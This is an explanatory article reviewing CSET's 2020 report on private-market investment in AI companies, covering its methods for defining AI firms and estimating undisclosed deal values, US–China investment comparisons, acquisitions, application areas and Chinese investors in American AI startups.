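# "Tracking AI Investment": CSET's 2020 Report on Private Funding of AI Companies

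## What the report measured and how its figures were made

"Tracking AI Investment: Initial Findings from the Private Markets" is a report on who funds artificial intelligence companies, in which countries and for what uses. Zachary Arnold, Ilya Rahkovsky and Tina Huang published it in September 2020 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University. They used commercial records of deals made between 2015 and 2019 to measure private-market investment, which is money paid for ownership stakes in companies whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange. Their headline figure is nearly $40 billion of disclosed investment in privately held AI companies in 2019, across more than 3,100 deals. By CSET's count, American companies received 64 percent of that money.

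Arnold was then a research fellow at CSET, Rahkovsky a data analyst and Huang a research analyst. They wrote for American policymakers, and they argued for tracking private investment because the builders of strategic technology had changed. Governments once led the development of nuclear energy and networked computing, and they also funded early work on AI techniques. By 2020 they relied mostly on companies for AI software, skilled people and new advances. Arnold made the same point in an article adapted from the report, Brookings' *What investment trends reveal about the global AI landscape*, citing a remark by former US defense secretary Ash Carter that he now had to go outside the Pentagon to get important technology.

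A government in that position can still subsidise research, form partnerships with companies, screen foreign investment, impose sanctions or control exports. These measures all affect a market, and officials can easily do damage with them if they do not know where the companies are, who funds them and what they make. The authors also worried about security, because a rival state could harness its own companies, or co-opt, subvert or steal from American ones, possibly by buying a stake in them. In December 2020 Arnold discussed the findings at CSET's *Following the Money*, a public event with Sarah Sewall of In-Q-Tel, the investment firm that backs startups on behalf of American intelligence agencies.

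The report covers three kinds of investment. Venture capital is money that investment funds, companies or wealthy individuals pay for stakes in young companies, usually in several rounds as those companies grow. Private equity is investment, typically by a fund in a more mature company, that often buys a controlling stake to sell later. Mergers and acquisitions are deals in which one company buys another or the two combine. The total of all three is a broad measure of how much investors and buyers will pay for AI companies, but it does not measure research spending. Most of the money in a venture round goes to the company, which can spend it on engineers and computers, while the price of an acquisition goes mainly to the previous owners.

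### Deciding what an AI company is

"Tracking AI Investment" defined a privately held AI company as a for-profit business, including a state-owned one, that focuses on AI and does not trade on a stock exchange. Mutis (2020), in *Privately Held AI Companies by Sector*, a CSET brief that took its companies from the report, explained that a company focuses on AI if its products and services rely significantly on AI or if it makes hardware specifically for developing or running AI. The definition would include a state-owned maker of facial-recognition cameras but not a university laboratory. It sets no size limit, so the data include large unlisted companies as well as new startups.

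The report excludes Alphabet, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft because they are publicly traded. Mutis explained that such companies matter a great deal to AI but are so diversified that including them would make it harder to see what is happening in AI-focused business. Someone who buys Amazon shares, for example, is mostly investing in shops, warehouses and data centres.

"Tracking AI Investment" identified companies that fit the definition by searching business descriptions in two commercial databases for AI-related keywords and combinations of keywords. The databases were Crunchbase, which covers companies, funding rounds and investors, and one from Refinitiv, a financial data provider. Using the same search, Mutis found 5,300 companies in January 2020, about 2,600 of them based in the United States.

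Crunchbase also offers an "artificial intelligence" tag, based on submissions from its registered users. CSET searched company descriptions instead, which let it apply a single test of its own to both databases but made the results depend on how companies present themselves. A startup looking for investors has reason to put "AI" in its description, and CSET acknowledged that such hype makes the figures less certain. *Using Machine Learning to Fill Gaps in Chinese AI Market Data* (Arnold, Boisson and colleagues, 2021) points out that keyword searches also miss companies whose descriptions are out of date or too general.

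The count of AI companies depends on the test used to identify them, even within one organisation. *From China to San Francisco* (Kagan, Gelles and Arnold, 2021) used the Crunchbase tag and found 3,029 American AI startups, while Mutis's keyword search found 2,600 American companies. The two lists are not quite comparable, because Kagan and colleagues drew theirs eight months later, in September 2020, and left out companies with more than 5,000 employees. Still, a gap of several hundred companies is large enough to matter to anyone who cites a number of "AI companies" as a fact about the economy.

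*Identifying AI-Related Companies* (Arnold, Gelles and Rahkovsky, 2020), which appeared two months before the report and shares two of its authors, showed how serious this problem can be. It ranked 164 companies, each of which had hired at least two recent graduates of top American PhD programmes in AI, by four measures: the number of those hires, all AI publications, papers at top AI conferences, and AI patent families (groups of filings that cover the same invention). IBM came first by patent families, with 9,047, and 30th by top conference papers. Sony was 7th by patent families and 36th by conference papers. LinkedIn was 9th by conference papers, but the researchers found no AI patents for it.

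Some of this spread comes from missing data. The conference count covered nine conferences but left out four others that were not in the publications database, including NeurIPS and ICML, two of the most important in machine learning. A fuller count might well have changed IBM's rank, but it probably would not have closed a gap of 29 places, and the argument does not depend on exact ranks. Patents reflect a company's capacity to commercialise a technique, while conference papers reflect research at an earlier stage, so an official concerned with trade may reasonably want a different list from one concerned with science.

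Arnold and colleagues treat business descriptions as evidence about a company's products. A keyword search of these descriptions therefore finds companies that sell AI or say that they do. It would miss a carmaker with a strong AI laboratory if its description mentions only cars, however many papers its staff published. Searching descriptions is defensible for a study of investment, because investors in a company that sells AI are plausibly paying for AI.

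### From companies to deals

After listing the companies, the authors collected the equity deals in which those companies were the targets, meaning they received the investment or were up for sale. Many deals have several investors, so the figure of 3,100 deals depends on how such deals are counted. The clearest account of the counting rule is in CSET's *Country Activity Tracker (CAT)*, an online tool that CSET launched in 2022 with methods adapted from the report. CAT counts a funding round with six investors as one deal and assigns it to the year in which the parties announced it. The report describes its count as "discrete transactions", which is consistent with this rule.

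Each target company then had to be classified by country and line of business. The report describes companies as "based" in a country, and both Mutis and the makers of the Tracker used the location of a company's headquarters to determine its nationality. This rule is easy to apply to thousands of companies, but it assigns a whole company to one place even if its founders, engineers and customers are elsewhere.

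"Tracking AI Investment" sorted companies into application areas such as transportation, business services, security and biometrics, and "general purpose" applications. This takes judgement when a company fits two areas. For example, a firm selling cameras that recognise drivers' faces belongs to both transportation and biometrics. In the Tracker, a company can count under several of the 37 fields that CSET later built from Crunchbase's industry labels, so totals by field can add up to more than the overall total.

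### Estimating the amounts nobody disclosed

Companies often announce a deal without its price, so "Tracking AI Investment" gives two totals. Disclosed value is the sum of the amounts that became public. Estimated value is that sum plus, for each deal with no public amount, the median amount in disclosed rounds at a similar stage of investment, in the same target country and the same year. "Stage" is a company's place in the usual sequence of fundraising, which runs from seed money through Series A, Series B and so on. CSET cites the 2020 report for this procedure in the Tracker's methodology.

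Suppose five companies in one country raise money at the same stage in the same year, and three of them disclose amounts of $5 million, $8 million and $30 million. The disclosed value is $43 million. The median, or middle amount in order of size, is $8 million, so the estimate counts each of the two undisclosed rounds as $8 million. This adds $16 million, for an estimated value of $59 million.

The obvious alternative is the mean, which here is about $14.3 million. But a single huge deal can greatly raise the mean, and such deals occur regularly in venture investment. The table shows the same example with the largest round changed from $30 million to $300 million (all amounts are invented and in millions of dollars).

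| Disclosed rounds | Disclosed value | Total using the median | Total using the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 8, 30 | 43 | 59 | 71.7 |
| 5, 8, 300 | 313 | 329 | 521.7 |

If the mean were used, a single exceptionally large round would add more than $200 million to the estimated value of the two undisclosed rounds. Those rounds still add $16 million when the median is used.

The median is stable, but it is lower than the mean when a set of deals has many small amounts and a few very large ones. So if undisclosed deals were exactly like disclosed ones, including the large outliers, the method would underestimate the total on average. For example, the two missing rounds in the first row would together be worth about $28.7 million on average, but the estimate counts them as $16 million.

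But undisclosed deals may well differ from disclosed ones. Startups tend to announce large rounds and may prefer to keep small ones private. If the two missing rounds in the example were worth $2 million each, the true total would be $47 million and the estimate of $59 million would be too high. If one of them were a $100 million round that the investors wanted to keep from competitors, the estimate would be far too low. There is no way to tell from the disclosed deals which error is larger, because checking would require the missing amounts. Acquisitions are probably the hardest to estimate, since their prices range from a few million dollars for a small team to billions for an established company.

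The estimates can change the totals substantially. CSET judged that both the American and the global market could be twice as large as the public data indicated. The effect also varies by country. In the 2019 figures that Brookings published, estimation adds about a third to China's total and triples Japan's. Comparisons between countries can therefore depend on whether the totals include estimates, which makes it worth checking which total a quoted figure uses. CSET's current series, as presented in Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026), still includes such estimates.

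### Giving investors a nationality

The last step was to assign nationalities to investors. "Tracking AI Investment" counted only investors whose names were public, and it generally assigned an investing organisation to the country where it has its headquarters. The Tracker follows the same rule, and CSET gives the example of a San Francisco investment firm that counts as American even if most of the people whose money it manages are Chinese. The report acknowledges that these simplifications could lead it to underestimate Chinese activity.

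Deal records also seldom show how much each investor paid. As a result, nobody can add up the money that came from one country's investors, according to the documentation for *Country AI Activity Metrics*, the dataset from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) that is now behind the Tracker. Users can instead count the deals in which at least one of those investors took part, or add up the full value of those deals. If a Chinese fund puts $1 million into a $50 million round, the round counts as one deal with Chinese participation, and treating its full value as Chinese investment would overstate that investment fiftyfold.

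### What the figures leave out

The measure's limits come mostly from its definitions, which exclude investment in listed companies and therefore the market value of the biggest names in AI. They also exclude what any company, listed or not, spends on its own research from its own revenue. In 2020 this was a serious omission for anyone who wanted to know how much the private sector was putting into AI, because the large technology companies funded their laboratories this way. The measure does count a listed company's purchase of a private AI startup, because the target is private.

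The report's totals also exclude loans and grants, because neither buys a share of ownership. A company funded only by a government grant and a bank loan could grow for years without adding to the totals, and countries differ in how much they rely on this kind of funding.

The data end in late 2019, and the COVID-19 pandemic had already disrupted the market by the time the report was published. "Tracking AI Investment" warned that the pandemic was certain to reshape AI investment. The figures for the final year may also be incomplete, because databases keep adding deals after they happen. ETO now marks the years for which it considers its investment data materially complete.

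### How sure the authors were

CSET rated its confidence in each of the report's seven main findings in words rather than as probabilities. The terms low, moderate and high confidence resemble those used in American intelligence assessments. The finding that the United States had the largest market was rated "moderate to high". Findings about Chinese investors' small role abroad, the importance of acquisitions, and the applications companies focus on were rated "moderate". Only the finding that national security applications attract little direct private investment was rated "high". The lowest rating, "low to moderate", went to the finding that Chinese investors abroad do not seem to favour different applications from other investors.

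CSET wrote that its basic findings, especially the high-confidence ones, would be unlikely to change under a range of other approaches or assumptions. This suggests that a confidence rating reflects how much error a conclusion could survive, and has little to do with the precision of any dollar figure. For example, the finding that only a tiny fraction of companies make products specifically for governments could hold even if the keyword search missed many of them. Errors could more easily overturn a claim that two groups of investors behave alike, particularly when one group is small and some of its members are undisclosed.

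Arnold had used confidence ratings in much the same way the year before. In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) estimated with low to moderate confidence that China's government had spent a few billion dollars on AI research and development in 2018, and ruled out much higher figures with moderate to high confidence. Both statements relied on the same evidence, but the second would hold even with much larger errors in the estimate.

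## What the deal records showed about countries and industries

American companies attracted $25.2 billion of disclosed investment in 2019, 64 percent of the total, and CSET counted 1,412 deals targeting them. The United States comes first on every measure in the table below, which uses figures from Arnold's Brookings article. Values are in millions of dollars, with growth since 2015 in brackets.

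| Country of target | Disclosed value, 2019 | Deals, 2019 | Estimated value, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25,170 (+194%) | 1,412 (+36%) | 47,486 (+228%) |
| China | 5,446 (+71%) | 297 (+324%) | 7,165 (+102%) |
| Israel | 3,056 (+1,109%) | 141 (+110%) | 5,584 (+1,765%) |
| United Kingdom | 1,655 (+189%) | 259 (+82%) | 2,575 (+130%) |
| Canada | 885 (+307%) | 129 (+55%) | 1,629 (+392%) |
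| Japan | 510 (+1,031%) | 67 (+347%) | 1,574 (+3,133%) |
| India | 486 (+275%) | 153 (+178%) | 1,072 (+361%) |
| Germany | 356 (+164%) | 82 (+148%) | 802 (+95%) |
| Singapore | 314 (+248%) | 64 (+88%) | 352 (+160%) |
| France | 312 (+245%) | 54 (+32%) | 505 (+94%) |

The ranking of countries below the United States depends on the measure. Britain had nearly twice as many deals as Israel but about half the disclosed money. Daria Mehra of the analytics firm Quid found that Israel received the most AI investment per person, followed by Singapore, according to the summary of her presentation in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020). Dividing the disclosed totals above by population also puts Israel first, at more than $330 per person, but puts the United States (about $77) ahead of Singapore (about $55). China received about $4 per person.

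### Was China catching up?

The published growth rates imply the number of deals in 2015. American deals grew 36 percent to 1,412, so there were about 1,038 in 2015. Chinese deals grew 324 percent to 297, which implies only about 70 in 2015. The next table gives the American figure as a multiple of the Chinese one. These ratios are calculated from the published figures and do not appear in Arnold's article.

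| Measure | US lead over China, 2015 | US lead over China, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed value | 2.7 to 1 | 4.6 to 1 |
| Estimated value | 4.1 to 1 | 6.6 to 1 |
| Deal count | 14.8 to 1 | 4.8 to 1 |

The American lead over China grew by more than half in investment value but shrank by two-thirds in the number of deals. CSET wrote that there was little evidence of China narrowing the overall gap, but this is true only of value.

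The two trends are compatible because the average deal size changed in both countries. Dividing estimated value by the number of deals gives an average of about $51 million per Chinese deal in 2015 and $24 million in 2019, while the American average rose from about $14 million to $34 million. China had a small number of very large deals at the start of the period and many more deals of ordinary size by the end. *Chinese AI Startups Get More Investment Per Firm Than US Peers* (Lu, 2021) reported a similar concentration. Because there were fewer Chinese AI startups, they had received more than $60 million each on average, compared with less than $20 million for American ones.

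Whether deal count or total value is the better measure depends on the question. Deal count gives some indication of how many companies can find a backer, and a country with 297 deals probably has a broader industry than one with 70. But it gives a $500,000 seed round the same weight as a billion-dollar acquisition. It is also more sensitive to gaps in the databases. If Crunchbase and Refinitiv got better at recording small Chinese deals between 2015 and 2019, the count would have risen even if the actual number of deals had not, while the total value would hardly have changed. Better coverage may explain some of the 324 percent growth, though coverage would have had to improve a great deal to explain all of it.

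### China's boom and retreat

CSET assessed, with moderate to high confidence, that disclosed investment in Chinese AI companies roughly quintupled between 2015 and 2017 and then "fell back to near-2015 levels". Arnold's Brookings article similarly describes "little net growth" from 2015 to 2019, although his table shows growth of 71 percent.

Chinese investment grew 71 percent over four years to $5.4 billion, which implies a 2015 level of about $3.2 billion. A fivefold increase from that level puts the 2017 total at about $16 billion. Investment therefore rose by nearly $13 billion in two years and then lost more than four-fifths of that gain. The final total does look close to the 2015 level when compared with the 2017 peak, which mostly explains the phrase "little net growth." The phrase itself is harder to defend, because 71 percent over four years is about 14 percent a year. That was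 slow only by the standards of this market, where the American total grew about 31 percent a year.

Chinese venture capital as a whole also fell. South China Morning Post's *China’s venture capital market plummets amid trade war, tech start-up valuation concerns* reported figures from the data firm Preqin. Investment fell 77 percent, from $41.3 billion in the second quarter of 2018 to $9.4 billion a year later, and the number of deals roughly halved. Excluding a single $14 billion round for the payments company Ant Financial from the 2018 figure, the drop is still about 66 percent.

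Much of the trouble began with the funds that invest in startups. Chinese banks had been a main source of money for funds that raise and invest in yuan, but they cut the off-balance-sheet lending that supplied it as the government tried to reduce debt in the financial system. In Caixin Global's *Private Funds Find It Harder to Raise Money as Economy Cools* (2019), a fundraiser at one venture firm said that in early 2018 every bank her firm had worked with told it they had nothing available that year. Yuan funds raised 870 billion yuan ($128 billion) in 2018, down more than a third. The journalists He and Sito, using another data provider, reported a fall of 72 percent for Chinese private equity and venture funds in the first nine months of the year. The two figures cover different funds and periods, and the size of the fall is uncertain, but fundraising did fall.

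Foreign investors also pulled back from China. *China tech’s venture capital boom is going cold* (Elegant, 2020) reported that American venture investment in China peaked at $17.4 billion in 2018 and that the research firm Rhodium Group expected only $4 billion for 2019. A Hong Kong investor told Elegant that Washington's blacklisting of Chinese technology companies put off Americans who hoped the companies they backed would list on US stock markets. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes how foreign venture capital had played a major part in financing Chinese technology before 2018.

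Some investors had also lost patience with AI itself. Chris Lai, a partner at the Beijing firm Shunwei Capital, told the South China Morning Post for its article *China's AI start-ups are closing more funding deals* that investors sensed a bubble in the second half of 2018. Lai said that most AI projects had not performed strongly and that most applications were in surveillance cameras.

It is hard to say how much each cause contributed. In Kenan Institute's *Is Chinese Venture Capital Booming or Pausing?*, finance professor Christian Lundblad blamed American trade policy, Chinese investment policy and the normal ups and downs of a developing market. Tariffs cannot be the whole explanation, because the banks turned funds away months before the first major American tariffs on Chinese goods took effect in July 2018. The distinction matters for the CSET findings because a shortage of credit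 can end within a year or two, while a political break between the two countries may last longer.

### How acquisitions change the comparison

CSET found, with moderate confidence, that mergers and acquisitions made up a significant share of AI investment outside China. Their total value there may have exceeded that of venture capital from 2015 to 2019, but the comparison is uncertain because it relies on estimated prices for acquisitions with unpublished terms.

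Including acquisitions lowers China's share because buyers seldom acquire Chinese companies. For example, if venture investors put $30 billion into Chinese AI companies and $70 billion into AI companies elsewhere, China has 30 percent of the venture funding. If buyers then spend $5 billion on acquisitions in China and $80 billion elsewhere, China's share of the combined total is about 19 percent, although its startups have as much venture money as before.

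CSET suggested that Chinese restrictions on foreign investment may help explain the shortage of acquisitions, because they keep out some potential buyers. Another likely reason is that investors in Chinese technology companies historically preferred a stock market listing to a sale, according to Chambers' *Technology M&A 2025*. Acquisitions became Chinese institutional investors' main way to get their money back only after the period CSET studied, when regulators made listings harder, according to Yicai Global's *M&As Overtake IPOs as Main Route for China’s Venture Capitalists*.

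This preference biases the figures. When an American startup is sold for $1 billion, the full price goes into the American total. When a Chinese startup of the same value lists on a stock exchange, the money it raises from the public does not count, and the company drops out of the data. Two equally successful industries could therefore have quite different totals.

The sale of DeepMind, a London AI company, shows that an acquisition can be very different from new money for research. According to *Acquiring AI Companies* (Corrigan, Luong and Schoeberl, 2024), DeepMind had raised more than $26 million by the spring of 2012, and Google bought it in 2014 for $650 million. Had the sale fallen within CSET's period, it would have added $650 million to Britain's total. The British government has since noted that the sale may have set back the country's own AI sector. Cross-border purchases like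 this are common. Corrigan and colleagues counted 503 foreign AI companies that American firms bought between 2014 and 2023, and 271 American ones that foreign firms bought.

In a small country, one acquisition can greatly change the annual total. Intel announced in December 2019 that it was buying Habana Labs, an Israeli designer of AI chips, for about $2 billion. CSET's data end in late 2019, so they may or may not include this deal. If they do, it accounts for about two-thirds of Israel's disclosed value that year. Without it, Israel's total would be about $1.1 billion, less than Britain's, and its growth since 2015 would be about 320 percent instead of 1,109 percent.

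A single company can skew the figures even in a large market. More than half of the $6.84 billion that went into Chinese technology startups in the last quarter of 2019 went to one data centre operator, Elegant reported. Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence* (2024), which uses a later version of CSET's data, includes a warning that one-off events such as large acquisitions can distort a year's figures. A low starting point also exaggerates growth. Japan's estimated value grew by 3,133 percent from only about $49 million in 2015, but the increase of $1.5 billion was less than a twentieth of the American increase.

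### What the companies made

CSET concluded, with moderate confidence, that most privately held AI companies focused on transportation, business services or general purpose applications. Investment in China leaned more towards transportation, security and biometrics, and arts and leisure. Investment in the United States and elsewhere leaned more towards business uses, general purpose applications, and medicine and life sciences. CSET thought China's active industrial policy and the greater American reliance on private companies might help explain the difference.

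These application areas describe what a product is for, which standard industry codes often do not. Mutis sorted about 1,300 of the American companies by such codes and found that 49 percent were software publishers and only 1.3 percent were in health care. A company that sells software for reading X-rays would fall under medicine in CSET's scheme but could easily be classed as a software publisher under the industry codes.

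Arnold's article gives full figures from 2015 to 2019 for two areas that matter to governments, with values in millions of dollars.

| Application area and measure | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and biometrics: disclosed value | 6,091 | 5,553 | 1,070 |
| Security and biometrics: estimated value | 11,790 | 5,843 | 3,503 |
| Security and biometrics: deals | 399 | 50 | 252 |
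| Security and biometrics: share of region's disclosed value | 7% | 13% | 4% |
| Military, public safety and government: disclosed value | 623 | 26 | 96 |
| Military, public safety and government: estimated value | 772 | 326 | 106 |
| Military, public safety and government: deals | 44 | 4 | 33 |
| Military, public safety and government: share of region's disclosed value | 1% | 0% | 0% |

In security and biometrics, which includes facial recognition, the United States led China by only about 10 percent in disclosed value but by two to one in estimated value. Nearly all of that difference comes from CSET's estimates for undisclosed deals, which add $5.7 billion to the American figure and $290 million to the Chinese one. The American deals without a public price were surely worth something, so the true lead was probably more than 10 percent. Whether it was close to two to one depends on how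 well the median of disclosed deals represents the undisclosed ones.

The Chinese money was also concentrated in unusually large deals. Fifty security and biometrics deals brought in $5.6 billion, an average of $111 million each, while the American average was about $15 million. These five-year totals reflect the boom more than the market that remained in 2019. If security and biometrics was 13 percent of China's disclosed total, that total was about $43 billion, and more than a third of it came in 2017 alone. Mehra's work at Quid gives some independent support for the specialisation, since it also found Chinese AI companies heavily focused on facial recognition. The other Chinese specialities she found, industrial automation and education technology, do not match CSET's list, but this may only mean that the two used different categories.

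AI companies that make products specifically for military, public safety or government use received about $745 million in disclosed investment worldwide over five years, well under 1 percent of the total for all AI companies. CSET is justified in its high confidence that this share is small, because it would still be small if the true figure were five times as large.

Comparisons between countries within the government AI category are less reliable. China's four deals had a disclosed value of $26 million and an estimated value of $326 million. At least one of the four must have had a public price, so the method assigned the other $300 million to at most three deals, an average of at least $100 million each. One or two missing prices are enough to make government AI look like a larger share of the Chinese market than of the American one.

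### Do the policy conclusions follow?

Arnold's first piece of advice in the Brookings article was not to panic about China. On investment, the figures support him, because the American lead in 2019 would survive some generous adjustments. Salaries are lower in China, so a dollar may pay for more engineering there, but even if it paid for twice as much, the United States would still lead by 2.3 to 1 in disclosed value. Adding the Chinese government's spending on AI research, which Acharya and Arnold put at a few billion dollars in 2018, would not close a gap of nearly $20 billion. A fair comparison would also have to add American public spending.

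But Arnold also wrote that China's AI prowess was often oversold. Investment data alone cannot establish that, because a country can trail in venture capital and acquisitions and still do excellent research. Luong (2024), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, described China as a leader in AI research by publications, citations and participation in top conferences. The advice also benefited from its timing. An official who looked at the same measure at the end of 2017 would have seen Chinese investment grow fivefold in two years, and might reasonably have been alarmed.

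Arnold's description of AI as a global wave rather than a contest between two countries fits the number of deals better than the amount invested. The United States and China together accounted for about 55 percent of deals in 2019 but about 78 percent of disclosed value. CSET wrote that investment in Western Europe, Israel, India, Japan and Singapore was growing quickly by all metrics, which overstates growth in France, where the number of deals rose only 32 percent in four years. Israel, Canada, India and Japan outgrew the United States on all three measures, while Britain and Germany outgrew it only in deals. There is a good case for cooperating with allies on trade and research, as Arnold recommended, though there would be even if their markets were growing more slowly.

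The weakest inference is that private companies may be neglecting public needs, including national security, AI safety and fairness. The data show that few investors fund specialists in government AI, but this doesn't mean governments lack AI, because they also adapt commercial products, as Arnold acknowledged. Luong gives the example of 4Paradigm, a Chinese company whose software has both civilian and military uses, and which won a contract in 2020 to supply the People's Liberation Army with decision-making software. Investment in such a company can easily fall under business services or general purpose applications. The data also leave out large, publicly traded defence contractors.

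Some of the money in these markets is not private in the ordinary sense. Luong describes Chinese government guidance funds, which combine state money with outside capital to invest in favoured industries. The state typically supplies 20 to 30 percent of a fund's target size, and the outside investors are often state-owned companies and banks. A stake in a Chinese AI company can therefore count as private-market investment even if it serves a purpose that officials chose.

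The figures offer almost no evidence about whether companies invest enough in safety and fairness. A medical software company's funding round looks the same whether the company spends a great deal on safety or nothing at all. Arnold may well have been right that profit-seeking companies underinvest in these things. The argument for this comes from economics and doesn't depend on the deal records, since it rests on the fact that a company bears only part of the harm its product causes.

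## What the investor records showed about Chinese money abroad

Deal records also name many of the investors. Arnold, Rahkovsky and Huang used those names to test a common fear in Washington, that Chinese investors were buying stakes in American AI companies to obtain sensitive technology. Kagan and colleagues explain that investors can sometimes use their position to get private technical information. They add that China's government has a well-documented history of acquiring technology by legal and illegal means, and an explicit strategy of investing in foreign AI companies.

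Fortune's *U.S. May Restrict Chinese Investment in Silicon Valley AI* (2017) raises a second concern, that a startup that accepts Chinese money may become off-limits to the Defense Department. The American military can then lose a supplier even if no technology leaks. At that time, the research firm CB Insights had tracked 29 investors from mainland China in American AI companies since 2012. That number was hard to interpret without the total number of investors and deals, and CSET's records supplied much of the missing information.

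### The committee that screens foreign investors

The US government screens these deals through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that the Treasury Department chairs. Under the process described in its annual report for 2025, CFIUS has 45 days to review a deal's national security risks once it accepts a full notice, and can take up to 45 more to investigate. It can clear the deal, clear it with conditions (such as limits on the investor's access to technical information), or refer it to the president, who can block it or order the investor to sell.

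The committee originally reviewed only foreign acquisitions. In 2018 Congress extended its powers to some stakes that give the investor no control, which allowed it to review many venture capital deals. Most filings are still voluntary. They are mandatory for certain investments in companies that work on "critical technologies", but the regulations define these mainly by export control lists, so an AI company whose products are not listed often does not have to file. Kagan and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the government rarely used the new power. The government had blocked only five investments in 30 years, although investors may have withdrawn others because they expected a block.

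### A small and shrinking share of deals

CSET concluded with moderate confidence that Chinese investors played a minor role outside China. Seven percent of deals in its data had at least one disclosed Chinese investor (a publicly named investor that CSET treated as Chinese), and the companies receiving the money were usually Chinese too. In the United States, disclosed Chinese investors took part in 2 percent of deals in 2019, down from a peak of 5 percent in 2016.

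Chinese investors took part in about 28 of the 1,412 American deals, or 2 percent, down from 5 percent. The number of deals with Chinese investors probably fell between 2015 and 2019. If it had stayed the same, the 36 percent growth in all American deals would have reduced the share only to about 3.7 percent.

The 2018 law cannot explain why the decline began, because the peak came two years earlier, though the law may have contributed later. Rhodium Group's *Two-Way Street* (2020) found that Chinese venture investment in American companies of all kinds peaked at around $3 billion in the first half of 2018. Both peaks can be right, because a few large rounds can keep the amount of money rising while Chinese investors join fewer deals.

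CSET also found no sign that Chinese investors abroad favoured defence-related companies, or that they chose different applications from other investors. It had only low to moderate confidence in this finding, which rested on few deals. The military, public safety and government category had just 44 American deals in five years. If Chinese investors joined these at the same rate as other American deals, 2 to 5 percent, they would appear in one or two of them. At twice that rate, they would appear in two to four, a difference too small to detect reliably.

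The category is also a poor guide to what a foreign military would want. Fortune described image recognition technology from Silicon Valley that an adversary could adapt for military use, but its maker might well be classified under business services or general purpose applications. CSET's finding is a reason to doubt that Chinese investors were systematically buying into defence startups, but it is much weaker evidence about sensitive technology in general.

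### Money that the records miss

Because companies rarely publish what each investor paid, CSET counted deals instead of dollars. Rhodium Group instead divided the value of each round among countries in proportion to the number of investors from each. In the earlier example, a Chinese fund puts $1 million into a $50 million round. If that fund were the only Chinese investor among five, Rhodium's method would credit China with $10 million, which is ten times too much but closer than treating the whole round as Chinese. The method can also understate China's share when the Chinese investor put in most of the money.

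A more serious problem is that an investor's headquarters may reveal little about whose money it invests. A venture fund has general partners, who run it, and limited partners, who supply most of the money. CSET's headquarters rule ignores where the limited partners are. According to Foreign Policy, a 2018 Reuters investigation found at least 20 Silicon Valley venture firms with Chinese limited partners linked to government entities. The magazine added that the 2018 law does not apply to limited partners, so the law misses much the same investment as CSET's statistics.

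It is unclear how much this matters for technology transfer. A limited partner usually has no seat on a startup's board and may learn little about its products. If the concern is who sees the technology, it is reasonable to record where the people who run the fund are located. But that location is misleading if the limited partners have influence or information that the public cannot see.

The rule can also overstate Chinese involvement. Kagan and colleagues' list of active Chinese investors includes Sequoia Capital China, then the Chinese arm of a Californian firm. But counting by headquarters did pick up an investor with state money. IDG Capital, also on the list, had received money from Chinese government funds, according to The China Project's *Under-the-radar private Chinese investments are a blind spot for U.S. regulators*.

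Some investors deliberately hide their stakes, and Arnold acknowledged in his Brookings article that Chinese investors may operate through foreign subsidiaries that obscure their interests. Three asset managers with Chinese backing later told the Financial Times that they had sold over $30 million of stock in SpaceX, Neuralink and the AI company xAI through vehicles that hid the buyers' identities, according to Deccan Herald's *Chinese investors privately take stakes in Elon Musk's companies*. That sum is tiny beside the $25.2 billion that American AI companies attracted in 2019, but it comes from only three managers who were willing to talk.

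The purpose of such investments is also hard to establish. The Standard's *Chinese investors privately pour millions into Elon Musk* reported that the Financial Times had described these investments as mainly for profit. ProPublica noted that the deals limited the information investors received. But it later reported that court records show a middleman in 2021 promised a potential investor in China quarterly updates on SpaceX's business, visits to the company and a chance to interview its chief financial officer. The promise does not prove that anyone got this access, but it shows that indirect investors can be offered more than a financial return.

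Even with better records, the share of deals involving Chinese investors would not show whether a few of those deals were harmful. Chinese investors took part in 28 American deals in 2019, or 2 percent of the total, and that share would be the same if one of the 28 had given a military supplier the design of an important chip. CSET recognised this and wrote that regulators would have difficulty finding such cases without unduly disrupting the market.

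### Why leading startups looked different

In February 2021 Kagan, Gelles and Arnold published figures that seem at first to contradict the report. They took 177 leading American AI startups from lists that Forbes and CB Insights compiled in 2019 and 2020, and found 1,191 investors in them. Of those with a known location, 5 percent were in China or Hong Kong, more than in any other foreign country. The table compares these startups with 151 leading startups outside AI and with all the American AI startups they found in Crunchbase. "Chinese" here includes Hong Kong.

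| Measure | Leading AI startups | Leading startups outside AI | All AI startups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese share of investors | 5% | 2% | 4% |
| Startups with a Chinese investor | 20% | 13% | 7% |
| Funding rounds with a Chinese investor | 8% | 6% | 5% |
| Share of money raised in those rounds | 15% | 15% | 12% |

Chinese investors can make up 5 percent of investors but take part in only 2 percent of deals. Suppose 100 investors, five of them Chinese, fund a group of startups. If the startups complete 250 deals and each Chinese investor joins a different one, Chinese investors take part in five deals, or 2 percent. The Chinese investors in the records also backed few startups each, with none backing more than four of the 177.

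The two studies also cover different years and types of deals. The report's 2 percent is for 2019 alone, while the closest figure from Kagan and colleagues, 5 percent of funding rounds across all AI startups, covers many years. Timing cannot explain the whole gap, though, because 5 percent was the highest share the report found in any year. Acquisitions, which the report counts but Kagan and colleagues do not, probably explain some of the rest. For example, if Chinese investors joined 5 of 100 funding rounds and none of 50 acquisitions, their share of all 150 deals would be 3.3 percent.

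Kagan and colleagues concluded that Chinese investors were more likely to invest in AI startups than in other industries. They made up 5 percent of investors in AI startups and 2 percent in other startups, but the evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. Three of the 177 AI startups, Pony.ai, TuSimple and Kneron, had 28 of the group's roughly 50 Chinese investors. Pony.ai launched in both China and California, and the other two split their operations between the countries, so their Chinese backing is unsurprising. Without these three, the Chinese share of investors in AI startups could be as low as about 2.5 percent.

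The other rows of the table give little more support. One note in the brief describes the difference between 20 and 13 percent of startups as statistically significant, but another reports that a focus on AI had no significant effect on whether a startup had a Chinese investor. The second note looks right, because with groups of this size a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in nine. Funding rounds at leading AI startups were also not significantly more likely to include a Chinese investor than rounds at other leading startups. According to the brief, it was unclear whether the investors wanted profit, technology or both.

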